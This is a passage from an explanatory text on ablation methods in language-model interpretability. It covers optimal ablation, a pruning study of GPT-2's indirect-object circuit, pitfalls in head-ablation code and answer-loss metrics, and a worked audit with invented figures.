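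Li and Janson call this effect spoofing and propose a way to reduce it. Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss:

a* = argminₐ E[loss when the component always outputs a]

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest loss. A constant carries no information about the input, so this still disables the component. If zero ablation raises the loss by 0.50 nats and optimal ablation raises it by 0.10, at least 0.40 nats of the damage from zero ablation came from the zeros disrupting later layers. This disruption is probably why zeroing four massive activations destroyed LLaMA2-7B's performance, while replacing them with their averages did no harm.

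The replacement value doesn't always matter much. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applied the methods of brain-lesion research to five models with about a billion parameters each, setting between a quarter and all of a component's weights to zero. Setting the weights to their averages instead gave similar results.

Some ablations damage far more than the ability they target. Park and colleagues zeroed five to ten heads that belonged to a circuit for trivia questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores on three mathematics tests and a science test all fell to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the science score fell by one point, and two of the mathematics scores rose. The smaller model probably failed because it could no longer write usable answers, not because its trivia heads do mathematics. It may have needed those heads for every task, or zeroing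 them may have disrupted its later layers.

### Twelve pruned copies of GPT-2

Researchers know the indirect-object circuit well enough to use it to check whether ordinary measures of damage reflect what has happened inside a model. In October 2026, Faumi and Sumanathilaka did this in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, using twelve pruned copies of GPT-2 small. From each copy they removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, chosen by magnitude or at random, and they did not retrain any copy.

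They measured perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested the copies on 300 indirect-object sentences. They also tested the copies on a second ability with a known circuit, completing prompts of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two digits that make the second year later than the first are correct.

| Copy | Perplexity | Right name preferred | Logit difference | Later year given |
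|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.5 | 94.8% | 2.94 | 94.0% |
| Heads by magnitude, 30% | 23.4 | 51.4% | 0.20 | 66.1% |
| Heads at random, 30% | 140.1 | 36.4% | −0.71 | 49.9% |
| Neurons by magnitude, 30% | 74.6 | 17.7% | −2.48 | 0.2% |
| Neurons at random, 30% | 102.1 | 35.6% | −0.90 | 33.8% |
| Heads by magnitude, 50% | 41.2 | 45.7% | −0.20 | 53.5% |
| Heads at random, 50% | 140.7 | 31.0% | −0.59 | 1.0% |
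| Neurons by magnitude, 50% | 262.3 | 33.7% | −1.32 | 0.0% |
| Neurons at random, 50% | 300.5 | 38.2% | −0.50 | 0.0% |
| Heads by magnitude, 70% | 83.8 | 47.9% | −0.11 | 17.7% |
| Heads at random, 70% | 538.4 | 41.6% | −0.24 | 8.2% |
| Neurons by magnitude, 70% | 18,934 | 42.2% | −0.69 | 0.0% |
| Neurons at random, 70% | 1,126 | 47.9% | −0.04 | 0.0% |

The copy that lost 30% of its neurons by magnitude had a perplexity of 74.6, about half that of the copy that lost 30% of its heads at random. By perplexity, it was the less damaged of the two. Yet it preferred the wrong name in more than four out of five sentences, while the copy that lost heads made a milder error.

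Faumi and Sumanathilaka distinguish two kinds of failure, which they call zeroing and inversion. Zeroing occurred when they pruned at least half the heads by magnitude. This removed the heads that write the answer, and the model chose between the names almost at random. Inversion occurred when they pruned 30% of the neurons by magnitude. All 26 heads of the circuit remained, but the name movers pushed the output towards the wrong name, and their contribution to the logit difference changed from +3.58 to −1.10. One of them gave 5% of its attention to the right name and 65% to the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute inversion to damage in the information that the heads read.

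Inversion may occur because a pruned model can still copy names but no longer rejects the repeated one. The wrong name appears twice in each sentence and the right name once, so such a model would probably favour the wrong name. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, kept only 21% of their direct contribution. Eleven of the twelve copies had a negative logit difference, as one would expect if pruning tended to damage the rejection of the repeated name before the copying.

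The study is weaker evidence against perplexity than the figures of 74.6 and 140.1 suggest. No copy chose between the names better than chance, so all twelve had lost the ability and differed only in how they failed. Across the twelve copies, the rank correlation between perplexity and the rate of wrong names is only 0.06. On the year test, where several copies kept part of the ability, the correlation between perplexity and errors is 0.78. The name test does show that the ability was gone by the time perplexity had doubled, as it had in the most mildly damaged copy.

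The two tasks don't form a double dissociation either. Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that neurons perform the year comparison but supply context to the heads in the name task. That may be true, but when they pruned by magnitude, removing neurons did more harm than removing heads on both tasks at every sparsity. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2's feed-forward blocks have twice as many weights as its attention blocks, so pruning 30% of the neurons removes twice as many weights as pruning 30% of the heads.

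The study used one small model and one random seed, so each random result comes from a single draw. Another draw of heads might not have produced a perplexity of 140. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which neurons were removed. The methods section lists those with the smallest input weights, but the explanation of inversion refers to losing those with the largest. If the methods section is right, that explanation needs revision.

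### Two ways to remove the same head

Ablation code sometimes doesn't remove the component the researcher intended. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, October 2026) compared two implementations of zero ablation in GPT-2 small. An attention block in this model joins the outputs of its twelve heads into a list of 768 numbers, 64 per head, then multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. Zeroing one head's 64 numbers before the multiplication removes that head, but zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes part of a result to which all twelve heads may have contributed.

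The wrong version is easy to write, and Huang found it in existing code. Huang applied both versions to each of the model's 144 heads and measured the harm on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and should produce the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

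With the correct version, Huang used half of 200 copying examples to pick the five most important heads and the other half to test them. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average. Heads drawn at random averaged 0.029, and other heads from the same layers averaged 0.051. The probability of so large an effect by chance is estimated as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

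where B is the number of random draws and k is how many of them matched or exceeded the selected heads. None of the 1,000 draws did, so p is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

To test whether these heads matter specifically for copying, Huang also measured the harm to simple addition. The harm to copying was greater by 0.139 nats, but random sets of heads often showed differences of similar size (p = 0.078). In a larger repeat, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads did affect copying much more than addition. The evidence from GPT-2 therefore supports the claim that copying depends on these heads, but not that they specialize in it.

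### Floors, ceilings and loss on the answer

Accuracy would have been useless for this comparison. The intact GPT-2 solved none of the 200 sums, so no ablation could lower its score (a floor effect). It scored 99.5% on the copying task, and a model that close to the ceiling can lose a good deal of confidence before any answer changes. The average log-probability of the right word was −0.83, or a probability of 0.44, so it could still fall a long way.

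Huang's solution was to measure loss on task answers. For N questions with known answers,

answer loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ ln p(answerᵢ | questionᵢ)

where the probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of their probabilities. This measure falls between corpus perplexity and accuracy, because it covers only the tokens that answer a question but still registers changes too small to alter the answer.

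*Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) divides the loss by the answer's length in bytes. It cites Heineman and colleagues, who argue that such measures are less noisy than accuracy for small models.

A change in answer loss can have more than one explanation. Judging from Huang's figures, removing the five selected heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct answers by about 0.27 nats on average, although accuracy stayed at zero. Since the intact model solved none of the sums, it had no arithmetic ability to lose, and the fall may reflect something simpler, such as a weaker tendency to write any number after an equals sign. A better control task would be one the intact model gets right perhaps 70% of the time.

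Answer loss also rises when a model becomes less confident in all its predictions. The logit difference avoids this by comparing the right answer with a specific wrong one. If damage halves the probability of both the right answer, "Mary", and the wrong answer, "John", the answer loss rises by 0.69 nats, but the logit difference doesn't change.

Separating two abilities requires tests with different prompts, because two scores computed from the same prediction are not independent. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tried to compare comprehension, measured by whether a model ranks the right continuation above a wrong one, with production, measured by what the model writes. A model that always writes its most probable token can't write the right one without also ranking it above the wrong one. So a model can never fail comprehension on an item and still pass production, which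 makes half of the double dissociation mathematically impossible. Both scores also contain the log-probability of the right answer, which accounted for most of the variation in each and made them seem linked. Saldaña Ulloa withdrew the comparison.

### A worked audit of ten heads

In this example, whose figures are invented, a researcher suspects that ten attention heads carry answers from a passage to the place where the model writes them. The researcher mean-ablates the heads and asks the same 1,000 questions in three formats, none of which was used to choose the heads. The model writes its answers instead of picking from options, so it would rarely get one right by guessing.

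The two kinds of control each use 200 random sets of other heads from the same layers. The size-matched sets contain ten heads each. The perplexity-matched sets are larger, with heads added until perplexity on ordinary text rises as much as it did for the suspected heads. The table gives the averages for the controls.

| Version | Corpus perplexity | KL divergence (nats) | Closed-book | Open-book | Overriding |
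|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8.00 | 0 | 50.0% | 84.0% | 64.0% |
| Suspected heads removed | 8.16 | 0.030 | 48.5% | 62.0% | 34.0% |
| Size-matched controls | 8.02 | 0.003 | 49.7% | 83.4% | 63.2% |
| Perplexity-matched controls | 8.16 | 0.029 | 45.0% | 80.0% | 61.0% |

We can conclude from the 2% rise in perplexity and the KL divergence that the model's predictions on ordinary text have changed a little on average. Neither figure distinguishes damage to the suspected heads from damage to the perplexity-matched controls, though the damage is very different.

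For the closed-book test, the researcher compares answers to the same questions. The altered model lost 60 right answers and gained 45, a net change of −1.5 points. With b answers lost, c gained and N questions, the standard error of the change is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

which comes to 1.0 point. (Treating the two runs as separate samples would give 2.2 points.) The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.5. The researcher can rule out a large loss of recall on these questions, but not a small one. Answer loss might reveal a small decline that accuracy misses.

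On the open-book test, the model missed 250 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 30 it had previously missed. The net loss is 22 points, with an interval of 19 to 25, so the model has become worse at answering with a passage. This could be because it failed to find the answer in the passage or because it ignored the passage and relied on memory.

The overriding test helps to separate these explanations if the researcher counts wrong answers by type. Suppose the intact model gave the stored fact 200 times and another wrong answer 160 times, while the altered model gave the stored fact 280 times and another wrong answer 380 times. The altered model gave 300 fewer answers from the passage, 80 more stored facts, and 220 more answers from neither source. It relies somewhat more on memory, but most of the loss comes from failing to get the answer from the passage.

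The size-matched controls show that these heads matter more than ten typical heads from the same layers, but the suspected heads could still be more important for everything. The perplexity-matched controls test that possibility. With the suspected heads removed, the model does better on closed-book questions than with the average control set removed (48.5% against 45.0%), but much worse on open-book questions (62.0% against 80.0%). If removing only 5 of the 200 control sets left closed-book accuracy as high, p is 6/201, or 0.03. If removing none of them lowered open-book accuracy as much, p is 1/201, or 0.005. It is therefore unlikely that the removals differ only in how much overall damage they do.

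The researcher may conclude that these heads contribute more to the use of passages, relative to recall, than other heads in those layers do. It doesn't follow that they do nothing else or that no other heads do the same work. Different results would have supported different conclusions:

| If instead | The researcher could conclude |
|---|---|
| Size-matched controls also lost about 22 points on the open-book test | Nothing special about these ten heads |
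| Perplexity-matched controls also lost about 22 points on the open-book test | The heads matter, but perhaps only because they matter for prediction in general |
| The intact model had scored 1% on closed-book questions | Nothing about whether recall survived |
| Nearly all lost answers on the overriding test became stored facts | The model may still be able to read the passage but favours its memory |
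| No test showed a loss | Other heads may have taken over, so the next step is to remove larger sets |

The researcher should repeat the ablation with another replacement value, preferably the optimal constant, in case the mean itself caused errors in later layers. The researcher should also repeat the audit on a separately trained copy of the model, which might use passages just as well with a different set of heads. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 50 copies of each of several small architectures from different random starting weights and looked for matching heads. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in another copy was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.
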